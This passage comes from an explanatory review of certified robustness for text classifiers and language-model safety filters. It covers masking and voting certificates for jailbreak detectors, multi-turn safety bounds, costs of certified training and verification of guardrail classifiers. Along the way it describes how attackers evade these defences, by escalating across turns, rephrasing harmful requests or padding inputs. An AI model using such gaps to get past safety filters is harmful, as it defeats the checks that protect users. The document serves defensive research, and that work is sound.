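The guarantee is therefore limited by the filter's accuracy, and it covers added tokens but not rewritten requests. The filter also checks 21 versions of each harmless prompt, and any of them could cause a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of versions independently, it would reject about 19 per cent of harmless prompts. Covering tokens added anywhere in the prompt takes far more checks, with 10,701 versions for up to three extra tokens in a 40-token prompt.

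Some much larger reported radii are inconsistent with the masking formula. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide tokens in the user's part of the prompt by stopping the model from attending to them, and fine-tune Llama 3 to cope with the gaps. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens with 70 per cent of the tokens visible. Their proof requires the winning label's lead to exceed 2Δ, which is 1.4 for one changed token, but no lead can exceed 1, so the proof cannot certify even one change. The theorem as printed has a weaker condition, but even that would allow at most seven tokens with the 100,000 copies they used.

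Their measurements do show how much accuracy would be lost by masking enough tokens for a valid radius. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy was 68.3 per cent with 90 per cent of the tokens visible, 56.1 per cent with 30 per cent and 34.2 per cent with 10 per cent. By the masking formula, a long prompt can be certified for at most one changed token when 30 per cent of its tokens are visible, and at most six when 10 per cent are. A separate detector could avoid some of this loss, because the main model would still receive the whole prompt.

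### Conversations of several turns

An attacker who can continue a conversation gets several attempts, and each can build on the last. If every turn has a guaranteed 95 per cent chance of staying safe, the guarantee for the whole conversation is 60 per cent after ten turns and 36 per cent after 20. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to slow this decline. They group the states of a conversation into clusters and use separate bounds for turns that stay within a cluster and turns that move to another. If most turns stay within a cluster and are safer than the worst case overall, the combined bound is higher. In their example, 17 turns at 98 per cent and three at 70 per cent give a guarantee of 24 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for 20 turns at 90 per cent.

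For GPT-4o, the reported lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten, when an attacker can make up to five character edits per turn. Multiplying the worst-case figures for each turn gives weaker bounds of 0.44 and 0.20. Even the stronger bound allows an unsafe answer in up to 45 per cent of five-turn conversations. In tests with an attack that gradually escalated its requests, 78 per cent of conversations stayed safe for five turns and 62 per cent for ten.

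The theorem requires worst-case probabilities over every safe state and every permitted message. Liu and colleagues estimate these from 100 samples per cluster, which can miss the worst case just as an attack can. They also give conditions under which part of the bound would follow from known properties of the model, but in many practical settings those conditions fail and the result is zero. The reported bounds are therefore not proven for GPT-4o, although neither of the two attacks tested reduced safety below them. The escalating attack also falls outside the formal guarantee because it changes what the user asks, not just a few characters.

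## What a guarantee costs in accuracy and computing time

Voting adds little to training time, but every prediction requires running the model hundreds or thousands of times. A classifier with certified training predicts in a single run, but it takes longer to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary text.

### Accuracy on unaltered text

On IMDB film reviews, Jia and colleagues' convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 89 per cent after normal training and 81 per cent after certified training. On SNLI sentence pairs, the clean accuracy of the model that sums word vectors fell from 83 to 79 per cent. Huang and colleagues compared four training methods on the same data and got these clean accuracies, in per cent.

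| Training | SST, typos | SST, synonyms | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 84.8 | 89.5 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 81.7 | 87.6 |

Certified training has the lowest clean accuracy in every column. It scores 1.9 to 5.6 points below normal training and 2.9 to 4.8 points below adversarial training, which slightly improved clean accuracy on two of the three tasks.

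The benefit varies much more. Compared with adversarial training, certified training raised exhaustive accuracy by 47.3 points for typos on SST, 5.5 for typos on AG News and only 1.9 for synonyms on SST. For synonyms, it therefore lost more accuracy on ordinary sentences than it gained on worst-case ones.

### How many attacks would justify the loss

Whether such an exchange pays depends on how often somebody attacks. Huang and colleagues do not work this out, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose a share q of the incoming texts arrives in its worst permitted version and the rest arrives unaltered. A classifier with clean accuracy C and exhaustive accuracy E then labels a share

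(1 − q)C + qE

of all texts correctly. If certified training loses L points of clean accuracy and gains G points of exhaustive accuracy, it comes out ahead when

q > L/(L + G).

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a weaker attacker, who uses HotFlip and misses whatever HotFlip misses.

| Texts | Clean points lost | Exhaustive points gained | Break-even, worst-case attacker | Break-even, HotFlip attacker |
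|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | 4.8 | 47.3 | 9% | never |
| SST, synonyms | 3.3 | 1.9 | 63% | 89% |
| AG News, typos | 2.9 | 5.5 | 35% | 64% |

On SST, which training method handles typos better depends on the attacker. Against HotFlip, the adversarially trained network scored 74.9 per cent and the certified one 73.1, and adversarial training was also better without an attack. Certified training does better only if attackers find typos that HotFlip misses. That isn't hard, since trying every possible typo in an SST sentence, one at a time, takes at most 205 attempts.

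The calculation also assumes that attackers pick texts at random and that all mistakes are equally harmful. Neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. A spammer disguises only spam, so the accuracy that matters under attack is accuracy on spam. If a mistake under attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share for synonyms would fall from 63 to about 15 per cent.

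The synonym figure is also uncertain because the 1.9-point gain amounts to about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences, and chance could easily shift it by a point either way. The break-even share would be 79 per cent with a gain of 0.9 points and 53 per cent with a gain of 2.9 points.

The decision is easier for a developer whose alternative is normal training. By the same formula, certified training breaks even with normal training at 8 per cent for typos on either data set and 32 per cent for synonyms. The bounds that Jia and colleagues reported support this. Their certified convolutional network was robust on at least 74.2 per cent of IMDB reviews and the normally trained one on at most 7.9 per cent. The gain is therefore at least 66 points, and the break-even share is at most about 11 per cent, as it is for SNLI.

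### Where the accuracy goes

Some of the accuracy loss would occur with any robust classifier. Suppose "decent" is a permitted substitute for both "great" and "passable". A favourable review that says "a great film" and an unfavourable one that says "a passable film" can then turn into the same sentence, so no classifier can be both robust and correct on the two reviews. A robust classifier must partly ignore the difference between "great" and "passable", which an ordinary classifier can still use.

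Certified networks also had trouble learning their training data. The certified convolutional network of Jia and colleagues correctly labelled only 86 per cent of its training reviews, while the normally trained network correctly labelled 89 per cent of reviews it had never seen. Making the certified network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the permitted substitutions may act like noise, but point out that a large enough network should be able to fit noisy data too. They think better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the accuracy.

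Loose bounds can do harm because training has to lower a computed worst case that no text reaches. The two-word classifier with the margin

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 1.5

was robust on its six permitted texts, but interval bounds could certify only a version without x₂. Training can therefore favour removing x₂, which changes nothing on those six texts. But on another text, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.2, it lowers the margin from 0.2 to −0.5. The network has started to mislabel an ordinary text in order to remove a danger that never existed.

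Results from image recognition suggest that the training method accounts for a good part of the loss in accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when each pixel may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. Plain IBP gives a clean accuracy of 67.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 56.0, while the paper's method gives 79.2 and 65.1. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, under the larger of the two permitted changes, plain IBP already reaches 98.5 per cent clean accuracy, and the newer method adds only 0.3 points. Text classifiers might benefit as the photograph classifiers did, but these experiments don't test that.

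Comparisons between two copies of the same small network also leave out the accuracy lost by choosing a small network. Huang and colleagues chose shallow networks because certified training is easier with them, and say that deeper ones could have better clean accuracy but looser bounds. Their networks were about as accurate as those in earlier published results for the same data, so a developer in 2019 gave up little by using a small network. Developers now give up more. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) lists a clean accuracy on IMDB of 92.1 per cent for BERT and 81.7 per cent for a convolutional network with interval training. Of that 10.4-point difference, 8 points separate the certified network from a normally trained one of the same kind. The other 2.4 come from giving up BERT, which is itself a small model by the standards of 2026.

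### Choosing a point on the curve

With certified training, developers can choose how to balance clean accuracy against robustness. Jia and colleagues trained convolutional networks while varying κ, the weight of the proven bound in the loss, with final values from 0.01 to 1.0. For each network, they plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under the genetic attack on 1,000 development reviews. They used the attack because interval bounds may be uninformative for networks trained in other ways.

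Each line joins the networks from one training method that no other network trained the same way beats on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. With certified training, a developer can give up some clean accuracy for much more accuracy under attack. Data augmentation keeps more clean accuracy, but even its most robust networks have low accuracy under attack.

The break-even formula indicates where on the curve to stop. If a tenth of the texts are attacked, giving up one more point of clean accuracy is worthwhile only if it raises robust accuracy by more than nine points. If half are attacked, a gain of more than one point is enough.

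### Computing time

Jia and colleagues found that one pass through the training data took two to four times as long with certified training as with normal training. Total training time may increase by more than that, because they spent the first 20 to 50 passes gradually widening the intervals, which normal training doesn't require.

Adversarial training can take longer still. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) reports that it takes dozens of times as long as normal training even with attacks designed for speed. With a slow attack it is hardly possible. The genetic attack took over three hours on 1,000 reviews, so attacking each of the 25,000 reviews in the official IMDB training set once would take more than 75 hours at that rate. The attack would often finish sooner against a less robust network, because it stops when it succeeds,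 but the developer would have to repeat it on every pass through the training set.

Interval bounds save the most time in checking a finished network. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for the same 1,000 reviews in five seconds, or about 5 milliseconds per review. An attack took 11 seconds per review, and it can't prove anything when it fails.

Counting model runs allows a comparison with other ways of getting a guarantee. The table gives the largest number of runs for any one sentence in the SST test set.

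| Check | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Interval proof, any budget | 2 |
| Exhaustive test, one synonym | 49 |
| Exhaustive test, two synonyms | 674 |
| Vote over 1,000 random copies | 1,000 |
| Exhaustive test, three synonyms | 5,136 |
| Exhaustive test, two typos | 21,116 |
| Exhaustive test, three typos | 1,436,026 |

An interval proof needs two runs of the model, one for the upper limits and one for the lower. The method of Huang and colleagues needs slightly more computation because it also sends each single substitution through the first layer, up to 206 inputs for a sentence with typos. But this count does not grow with the number of substitutions the attacker is allowed to combine.

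For up to two synonyms, exhaustive testing takes fewer runs than a vote over 1,000 copies, works for a model of any size and gives the exact answer with no loss of accuracy. At three synonyms, voting takes fewer runs, but it may fail to certify a text that exhaustive testing would clear.

Interval bounds lose some of their advantage when texts are long or can change in length. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed characters to be inserted and deleted, both exhaustive testing and their version of interval bounds took so long on news articles that the researchers tested only 50.

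### Later comparisons on the same data

Adversarial training has improved since 2019, and Huang and colleagues tested only one simple form of it. ASCC, which trains on harmful mixtures of a word's vector and its substitutes' vectors, allows a fairer comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean text before the slash and the lowest percentage accuracy under any of three attacks after it. One attack uses genetic search, one uses particle swarm search, and one replaces words greedily.

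| Training | IMDB, convolutional | IMDB, recurrent | Yahoo!, convolutional | Yahoo!, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.7 / 0.6 | 89.1 / 0.2 | 72.6 / 4.9 | 74.7 / 6.5 |
| Certified (IBP) | 81.7 / 75.9 | 77.6 / 67.5 | 63.1 / 54.8 | 54.3 / 47.0 |
| ASCC | 84.8 / 74.0 | 84.3 / 74.2 | 69.0 / 58.4 | 70.7 / 61.7 |
| FTML | 88.1 / 81.1 | 87.2 / 78.8 | 69.4 / 65.0 | 71.4 / 67.8 |
| GBM | 90.2 / 76.3 | 89.6 / 76.8 | 72.8 / 66.1 | 73.0 / 67.0 |

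ASCC has better clean accuracy than certified training in all four columns and better attack accuracy in three. In the fourth, its attack accuracy is 1.9 points lower, which could be due to chance with 1,000 attacked texts. Certified training does worst on recurrent networks, where it loses 20 points of clean accuracy on Yahoo! Answers and, according to Yang and colleagues, 22 points on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops with five possible ratings.

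FTML and GBM both limit how strongly a substitution can affect the network. FTML, the method of Yang and colleagues, adjusts the word vectors during training. It reduces each word's average distance to its synonyms and increases its average distance to randomly chosen words, up to a limit. It adds little training time because it doesn't need to generate attacks.

GBM stands for growth bound matrix, the method introduced in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization*. Each entry Mᵢⱼ of the matrix is an upper limit on how fast output i can change with input number j. If the inputs change by δⱼ, output i therefore changes by at most

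Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|, summed over all j.

Training minimises (1 − β) times the ordinary loss plus β times the sum of all the entries. In a convolutional layer the entries come directly from the filter weights, so the developer doesn't have to compute intervals for each text. On IMDB the penalty reduced the convolutional network's sum from 10,475 to 4,010 without lowering clean accuracy.

The paper reports that each training pass for a recurrent network took 25 seconds with GBM and almost five minutes with IBP. This gap may be due as much to the software as to the methods. Jia and colleagues found that certified training takes at most four times as long as normal training. If that held here, normal training of the recurrent network would take at least 73 seconds per pass, nearly three times as long as training with GBM. For the convolutional network the gap was smaller, at five seconds against two.

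These results show that a developer can get high attack accuracy without losing 8 points of clean accuracy, but not that the networks are as robust as the certified ones, because all the figures after the slash are attack accuracies. Only IBP comes with a certification method that has proved tight on such networks. In the 2019 experiments, certified accuracy for a similar convolutional network on IMDB was within a point of attack accuracy. ASCC and FTML have no lower bound on worst-case accuracy. GBM could in principle supply one, by checking whether a text's margin exceeds the largest change that the matrix allows, but the paper does not report how many texts would pass this check.

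On Yahoo! Answers, the recurrent ASCC network would be less robust than the certified network only if all three attacks missed damaging versions of at least 14.7 per cent of the texts. That is possible, since HotFlip missed damaging typos for 49 per cent of SST sentences after adversarial training, but it missed damaging synonyms for only about 2 per cent. For recurrent networks, interval training seems worth using only if the developer needs the proof. For the convolutional network on IMDB, GBM is only 0.4 points more accurate under attack than the certified network, so the latter could be more robust if the attacks missed damaging versions of even a few texts.

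The figures have other limitations. The rows for normal training, IBP and ASCC are identical to the decimal in the 2022 and 2025 papers, so they amount to one set of measurements. The attacks normally take their substitutes from different dictionaries, and if any of those substitutes lay outside the lists used in training, the results are not strict upper bounds on robust accuracy for those lists. The 2025 paper leaves FTML out of its table, although FTML has the higher accuracy under attack in three of the four columns.

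*S-GBT*, the 2026 successor to GBM, loses the advantage in clean accuracy on convolutional networks, scoring 79.4 per cent on IMDB. Under the attack that lowers its accuracy most, it classifies about 64 per cent of all texts there correctly, well below the 75.9 per cent listed for IBP.

### What voting does to accuracy

Voting can use a large model, so it avoids the accuracy loss that comes from using a small one. In the 2025 comparison on IMDB, BERT alone has a clean accuracy of 92.1 per cent. SAFER, which votes over random synonyms, has 93.5 per cent, RanMASK, which votes over random masks, has 93.2, and Text-CRS has 91.5. *CluCERT* reports 91.0 per cent on SST, the highest of the voting methods it compares.

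High accuracy on clean text does not indicate how large a model's certificates are. The TextFooler attack, which replaces words with similar ones, reduced SAFER's accuracy to 9.5 per cent and RanMASK's to 22.0 per cent, while Text-CRS kept 84.4 per cent. Such attacks can change more words than a certificate covers, so the low figures are consistent with the proofs.

Larger certified radii usually come with lower accuracy. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the share of a text that random deletion removes, and certifies larger radii than RanMASK with a slight loss of clean accuracy. Its guarantee also covers insertions and deletions, while RanMASK's covers only replaced words. Sentiment and topic remain recognisable after many words are removed, but other tasks depend on more of the text. When Cheng and colleagues hid 90 per cent of the tokens in multiple-choice questions, Llama 3's accuracy fell by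 about half.

### The approaches side by side

The accuracy losses below are rough estimates because they come from different experiments. For the edit-distance method, LipsLev, the loss is the difference between its 74.8 per cent accuracy on AG News and the 89.5 per cent that Huang and colleagues obtained from a similar network with normal training.

| Approach | Guarantee | Changes covered | Largest model | Clean accuracy lost | Computing cost |
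|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | None | Any that developers can sample | 72 billion parameters | 0 to 3 points | Extra training copies |
| Adversarial training | None | Any that a search can find | 27 billion parameters | 0 to 5 points | A search at each training step, up to dozens of times normal training |
| Exhaustive testing | Exact | Small budgets | Any | None | Up to 1.4 million runs per SST sentence for three typos |
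| Certified training with intervals | Proof | Substitutions from fixed lists | Small convolutional, recurrent and attention networks | 2 to 8 points in 2019, up to 22 in later tests | 2 to 4 times normal training per pass, then about two runs per proof |
| Linear bounds | Proof | Small shifts of one or two word vectors | Six-layer transformer, about 9 million weights | Little, from simplified normalisation | Under a second to 16 minutes per proof |
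| Edit-distance bound (LipsLev) | Proof | Inserted, deleted and replaced characters | Small convolutional networks | About 15 points | One run per proof |
| Voting | Holds with a stated probability, for the vote only | Replaced words, in some versions also insertions and deletions | GPT-4o, as a detector of harmful requests | About 1 point or less on film reviews, far more on knowledge questions | Hundreds or thousands of runs per prediction |

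## What a certificate does not cover

The guarantees compared so far all concern a set of texts chosen in advance. A proof can show that a classifier labels every text in the set correctly, but not that the set matches what an attacker can do or what a reader would accept as the same text.

### Substitutes that change the meaning

Substituting a word can spoil the meaning of a sentence without changing its correct label. One of the failures that Huang and colleagues found by exhaustive testing came from replacing "fails loudly" with "fails aloud". The two adverbs mean nearly the same thing after "read", but "fails loudly" means "fails conspicuously", while "fails aloud" means hardly anything. The classifier still made an error, because a review that says a film fails is unfavourable with either adverb.

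*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that two well-known synonym attacks often changed the meaning of the text, and that 38 per cent of their substitutions introduced grammatical errors. Tightening the similarity rules to match human judgements cut the attacks' success rate by more than 70 percentage points. *How Far Are We from Real Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found that four common methods of generating substitutes produce many invalid ones, and that the usual automatic filters miss many of the resulting bad sentences. *How Do Humans Perceive Adversarial Text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing attacks are impractical where humans read the text.

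These studies are about attacks, but verifiers draw their lists of substitutes from similar sources. A certificate is still valid if the list is too long, because a proof for all the substitutes also covers the genuine synonyms among them. However, a longer list makes the proof harder to obtain, and it can require the classifier to make a mistake. Suppose the list for "cheap" contains both "inexpensive" and "shoddy". A certificate for the favourable review "the hotel was cheap" then proves that the classifier also calls "the hotel was shoddy" favourable.

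Stricter substitution lists avoid this, but the certificate then covers fewer substitutions. Under the strict rules in the comparison by Berger and colleagues, words had fewer than one permitted substitute on average.

### Changes outside the set

A writer can also express the same opinion in entirely different words. "I want those two hours back" and "a waste of an evening" are both unfavourable, but swapping synonyms cannot turn one into the other, so a certificate for the first does not cover the second.

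An attacker can also add more text than a certificate covers. For example, a spammer can leave the sales message unchanged and append a paragraph of harmless prose. Some proofs allow insertions, but only a small number of them. Adding a 40-character sentence counts as 40 edits under LipsLev, which could certify few SST sentences against even two edits.

Changes in word order are harder to capture in a rule. "I saw it yesterday" and "yesterday I saw it" mean the same thing, while "funny, not sad" and "sad, not funny" are opposites. A set of all reorderings would therefore include reversed opinions, and limiting it to the harmless ones would require a program that can tell whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is close to the task the classifier was meant to solve.

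Attackers will tend to use inputs outside the set a defense covers, as the attack with varied, natural-sounding prompts did against the model trained with continuous adversarial training.

### Boxes around embedded sentences

One way to include paraphrases is to define the set by meaning instead of by words. A sentence encoder is a network that turns a sentence into one vector, and it tends to put sentences with similar meanings close together. A developer takes a sentence, generates altered versions, encodes them all and draws a box around the vectors. A verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier that takes these vectors as input gives every point in the box the same label.

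A box around encoded sentences is only sure to contain the versions that the developer generated, so it may miss others, just as data augmentation can. The word boxes of Jia and colleagues avoid this problem because they enclose every permitted substitute.

A rough calculation shows how much such a box can miss. Suppose the vectors have 30 numbers that vary independently and the developer has drawn the box around 100 versions. In any one coordinate, the next version has a 2 in 101 chance of being the smallest or the largest so far, which would put it outside. The chance that it falls inside in all 30 coordinates is

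(1 − 2/101)³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Almost half of the new versions would be outside the box, even though they come from the same generator. A paraphrase by a person who writes differently could be much further from it.

Much of the box is also unrelated to the sentence. In 30 dimensions, a ball that touches every side of a cube fills about two parts in 100 trillion of the cube's volume, and the rest is in the corners. If the real versions of the sentence cluster around a centre, nearly all of the box is far from any of them.

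Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap, and they describe a trade-off in choosing the size of the regions. Small regions are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning. Enlarging them captures more paraphrases but may also include sentences that deserve the other label.

### The safeNLP benchmark

Casadio and colleagues turned this procedure into a benchmark, safeNLP, for the annual competition of neural-network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes safeNLP's two data sets. R-U-A-Robot contains questions users ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine, and Medical covers questions on which a chatbot might give harmful advice. For both, the developers altered characters and words and had a language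 model rephrase whole sentences.

The networks are tiny, with 4,226 weights and biases each. Each network takes a vector of 30 numbers, passes it through one layer of 128 ReLU units and returns two scores. The developers trained them adversarially, using a gradient search inside the boxes. The benchmark has 1,080 boxes, and a verifier gets 20 seconds for each.

The next table shows how many boxes several programs reported as proved and as refuted. The 2026 results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

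| Verifier | 2025: proved / refuted | 2026: proved / refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 / 647 | 418 / 662 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 418 / 662 |
| PyRAT | 331 / 647 | 387 / 660 |
| CORA | 338 / 644 | 258 / 639 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 161 / 662 |

α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in both years, settled every box. It starts with linear bounds like those in the transformer proofs. Where they are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example according to whether a ReLU unit is active, and bounds each case separately. For networks of this size, complete verification is therefore practical.

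About 60 per cent of the boxes failed in both years, despite the adversarial training. The competition reports don't show how many of these failures matter to a user. A refuted box contains a point with the wrong label, but refuting it doesn't require showing that any sentence corresponds to that point.

In the 2026 result, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, ran a gradient search for a counterexample and then made one attempt at a proof with linear bounds. It proved only 161 boxes safe, but its search found a counterexample in all 662 boxes that had one, so on this benchmark every box where it found none was safe. In the typo tests on SST, by contrast, HotFlip missed most of the damaging versions. SuperSimple could try any point in a box of 30 continuous numbers, whereas HotFlip was limited to real characters. Proofs were still needed to establish that SuperSimple's search had missed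 nothing.

In any domain, a certificate is only as reliable as the program that issues it. At the 2025 competition, a tool called SobolBox reported 795 safeNLP boxes as safe, 362 more than α,β-CROWN proved. SobolBox samples points and refines the most extreme ones, and its developer describes its verdicts of safety as unsound. At the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT 86 times and nnenum 54 times on safeNLP for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, though both tools had no penalties on the same benchmark the year before.

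Rounding can also make a counterexample break a property on one computer but not on another, as Kaulen and colleagues found. For 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample in a fixed software environment, which makes the scoring reproducible but cannot settle cases extremely close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that a separate program could check. These proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool. Vibecheck came second overall and received no penalty on safeNLP.

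### Certifying a guardrail

Casadio and colleagues suggest that small verified networks could screen the inputs of larger systems. Developers of language models already use filters called guardrail classifiers to detect harmful requests. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three guardrail classifiers they had trained themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The results therefore do not describe any filter in commercial use.

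They examined only the last step, the classification head, and not the transformer before it. The head takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the transformer's final vector, adds a constant, and converts the result z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The filter blocks a prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The interval rule for weighted sums is exact for a single layer, so it is enough to find the lowest score in a box. With weights of 2 and −1, a constant of −0.5 and a box of [1, 3] by [0, 1], the lowest z is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the lowest score is 0.62. At a threshold of 0.48, the filter would block every point in that box.

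Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each model and drew boxes around the final vectors, either one for all of them or one for each cluster. They first rotated the axes to fit the data, which makes the boxes tighter without affecting the proof. No configuration passed, because each contained a point that the filter would let through.

They conclude that the classifiers have provable safety holes. But they also ran the classifiers on the prompts that defined the boxes, and some of those toxic prompts scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below every threshold. A single box around all 10,000 vectors includes those prompts, so it had to fail. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts was enough to show this, without the geometry.

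The GPT-2 box would have failed the check even if the filter had caught every toxic prompt, because the check requires the filter to block everything in the box. In a test of how well the boxes separate harmless prompts from toxic ones, the GPT-2 box excluded only 56 of 100 harmless prompts, by the paper's definition of precision, which leaves 44 inside it. The filter wrongly blocks 25 of 100 harmless prompts. If both tests used the same 100, as they seem to have done, the filter correctly let through at least 19 of the harmless prompts inside the box.

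The boxes also miss many harmful prompts. The box around 9,900 toxic prompts contained 83 per cent of new toxic prompts from the same source for GPT-2, but only 23 per cent for Llama. Even a successful proof for Llama's box would therefore not have covered the other 77 per cent. Kezins and colleagues take Llama's low figure as evidence that the larger model spreads its representation of harm widely, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. By the calculation used above, a new prompt would fall inside a box around 9,900 others with a probability of 86 per cent in 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, and 44 per cent in Llama's 4,096.

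Their second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the vectors of the toxic prompts. A weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is normally distributed too, so if the sum has mean m and standard deviation s, the share of the distribution that the filter blocks is

1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m)/s),

where Φ(v) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than v standard deviations above its mean. The table compares this share with simple counts on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts. The lower threshold for BERT and GPT-2 is the lowest score of any toxic prompt in that test.

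| Classifier and threshold | Toxic prompts blocked | Share by the fitted model | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.48 | 86 | 55% | 6 |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100 | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 85 | 90% | 25 |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 100 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama, 0.80 | 100 | 80% | 3 |

The fitted share does not work as a lower bound, because it is above the count for GPT-2 at its usual threshold, though it is well below the count for Llama and for BERT at its usual threshold. The counts are somewhat too favourable, because the researchers chose the thresholds on these same prompts. But the fitted shares are hard to call certificates, since the share for BERT at the lower threshold rounds to 100 per cent even though some of the 10,000 known toxic prompts still get through. That threshold also blocks 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

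The largest omission is the encoder, the transformer that turns a prompt into a vector. An attacker changes the prompt's words, and the proof doesn't limit how far a synonym or a typo can move the vector, so one change might move it out of a certified region. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they verify only the head and that analyzing the whole model remains an open problem. They also can't turn a failing point back into a prompt, so a developer can't read the counterexample or add it to the training data.

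### One text at a time

Even a proof that covers the whole network, from the words to the label, applies only to one text and its permitted versions. Jia and colleagues certified their convolutional network on 74.2 per cent of 1,000 film reviews. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all reviews from the same source is about 71 to 77 per cent. The figure cannot be used to predict the share for restaurant reviews, or for film reviews written ten years later.

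No robustness proof for a useful classifier can cover every possible text, because chains of synonyms connect "good" with "bad". A classifier that tells "a good film" from "a bad film" must be fragile on some text between them, so any proof must be limited to a specified set of texts.

A developer can instead compute a new certificate for each text that arrives, which takes a few milliseconds with interval bounds. But the correct label of a new text is unknown, so the certificate can only prove that the classifier gives every permitted version of the text the same label. If the classifier gives a review and all its permitted versions the same wrong label, the review still gets a certificate.

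The text that arrives may already be the attacker's version, in which case its certificate covers the original only if its own perturbation set contains the original. Lists of nearest neighbours don't guarantee this. "Aloud" may be among the eight nearest neighbours of "loudly" while "loudly" is only the tenth nearest neighbour of "aloud". The same can happen with the typos of Huang and colleagues, who gave each character a single replacement. If "e" may become "r" but "r" may only become "t", a certificate for the misspelt word "sern" doesn't cover "seen". Developers can fix this by adding every reverse substitution to the lists, though this makes the sets larger. Proofs that allow any word to replace any other don't have this problem.

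The developer also has to decide what to do with texts that fail certification. Sending them to human reviewers is reasonable if there are few, but an attacker who can produce such texts at will could overwhelm the reviewers without changing a label.

### Text without a single label

A language model that writes an answer has no label to preserve, and its wording can change without making the answer worse. "Yes, it opens at nine" and "It does, from 9 a.m." are equally good replies, so requiring proof that the output never changes is too strict. A weaker requirement, such as that the answer stays true or harmless, needs a way to judge answers. If another model judges them, the guarantee applies to that model's judgments, including its mistakes. The token-level certificates for language-model safety mostly avoid this problem by certifying a detector that reads the request, so the proof does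 not cover the answer.

*Lumos* (December 2025) attempts to state requirements for language models in a form that a program can check. It provides a small programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. The developer arranges the material in a graph, and the program builds prompts from randomly chosen parts of it. A statistical method then bounds the probability that the model behaves as required, based on its answers to those prompts.

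Writing the requirement as a program makes it explicit, so another researcher can read it, dispute it or run it on a different model. However, the result concerns the average over a distribution, like the loss that data augmentation reduces. Even if the model answers every sampled prompt acceptably, the bound still allows a small share of prompts to fail, and these could include prompts that an attacker would find and use every time.

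### Whether a stated set is better than none

Advocates of verification can accept most of these limits and still defend their approach. As Kezins and colleagues point out in arguing for proofs, a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can rule out only the attacks it tried. A verifier covers everything in a set that anyone can inspect, and researchers can widen the set if it is too small.

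The first half of this reply is strong when the set consists of words or characters. Critics can object to "fails aloud" because they can read the list that permits it. A bank worried about typos can check whether the permitted typos match its customers' keyboards. The set also separates two questions that an attack mixes together, namely which changes should be harmless and whether the classifier withstands them.

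A certificate is weaker for regions of an embedding space. A program can check a box given by 30 pairs of numbers in seconds, but no reader can tell from the numbers which sentences the box includes. The GPT-2 box was defined exactly, yet it included dozens of harmless prompts, which the researchers discovered only when they tested it with real text. Along with the proof, anyone who relies on such a region needs to know how many new paraphrases fall inside it and how many sentences with a different correct label do.

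Certificates already cover more combinations of substitutions than any attack could list, and newer methods also cover insertions and deletions. But widening the set of texts a certificate covers makes the classifier withstand more changes, so certified accuracy falls, as it did for LipsLev at two edits. Some of that loss comes from loose bounds, which better methods could tighten. The rest is unavoidable for any method once the set includes texts whose correct labels differ, and a rule broad enough to allow free paraphrase is likely to include some.

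Red teams can also state which changes they allowed and how many attempts they made, but a proof adds certainty about every input in the allowed set. That certainty is most useful when the allowed changes are narrow and easy to list, as with typos, and when an attacker has reason to stay within them. For example, a spammer who must keep a product name recognisable may have little choice but to misspell it, whereas someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can rephrase the request.
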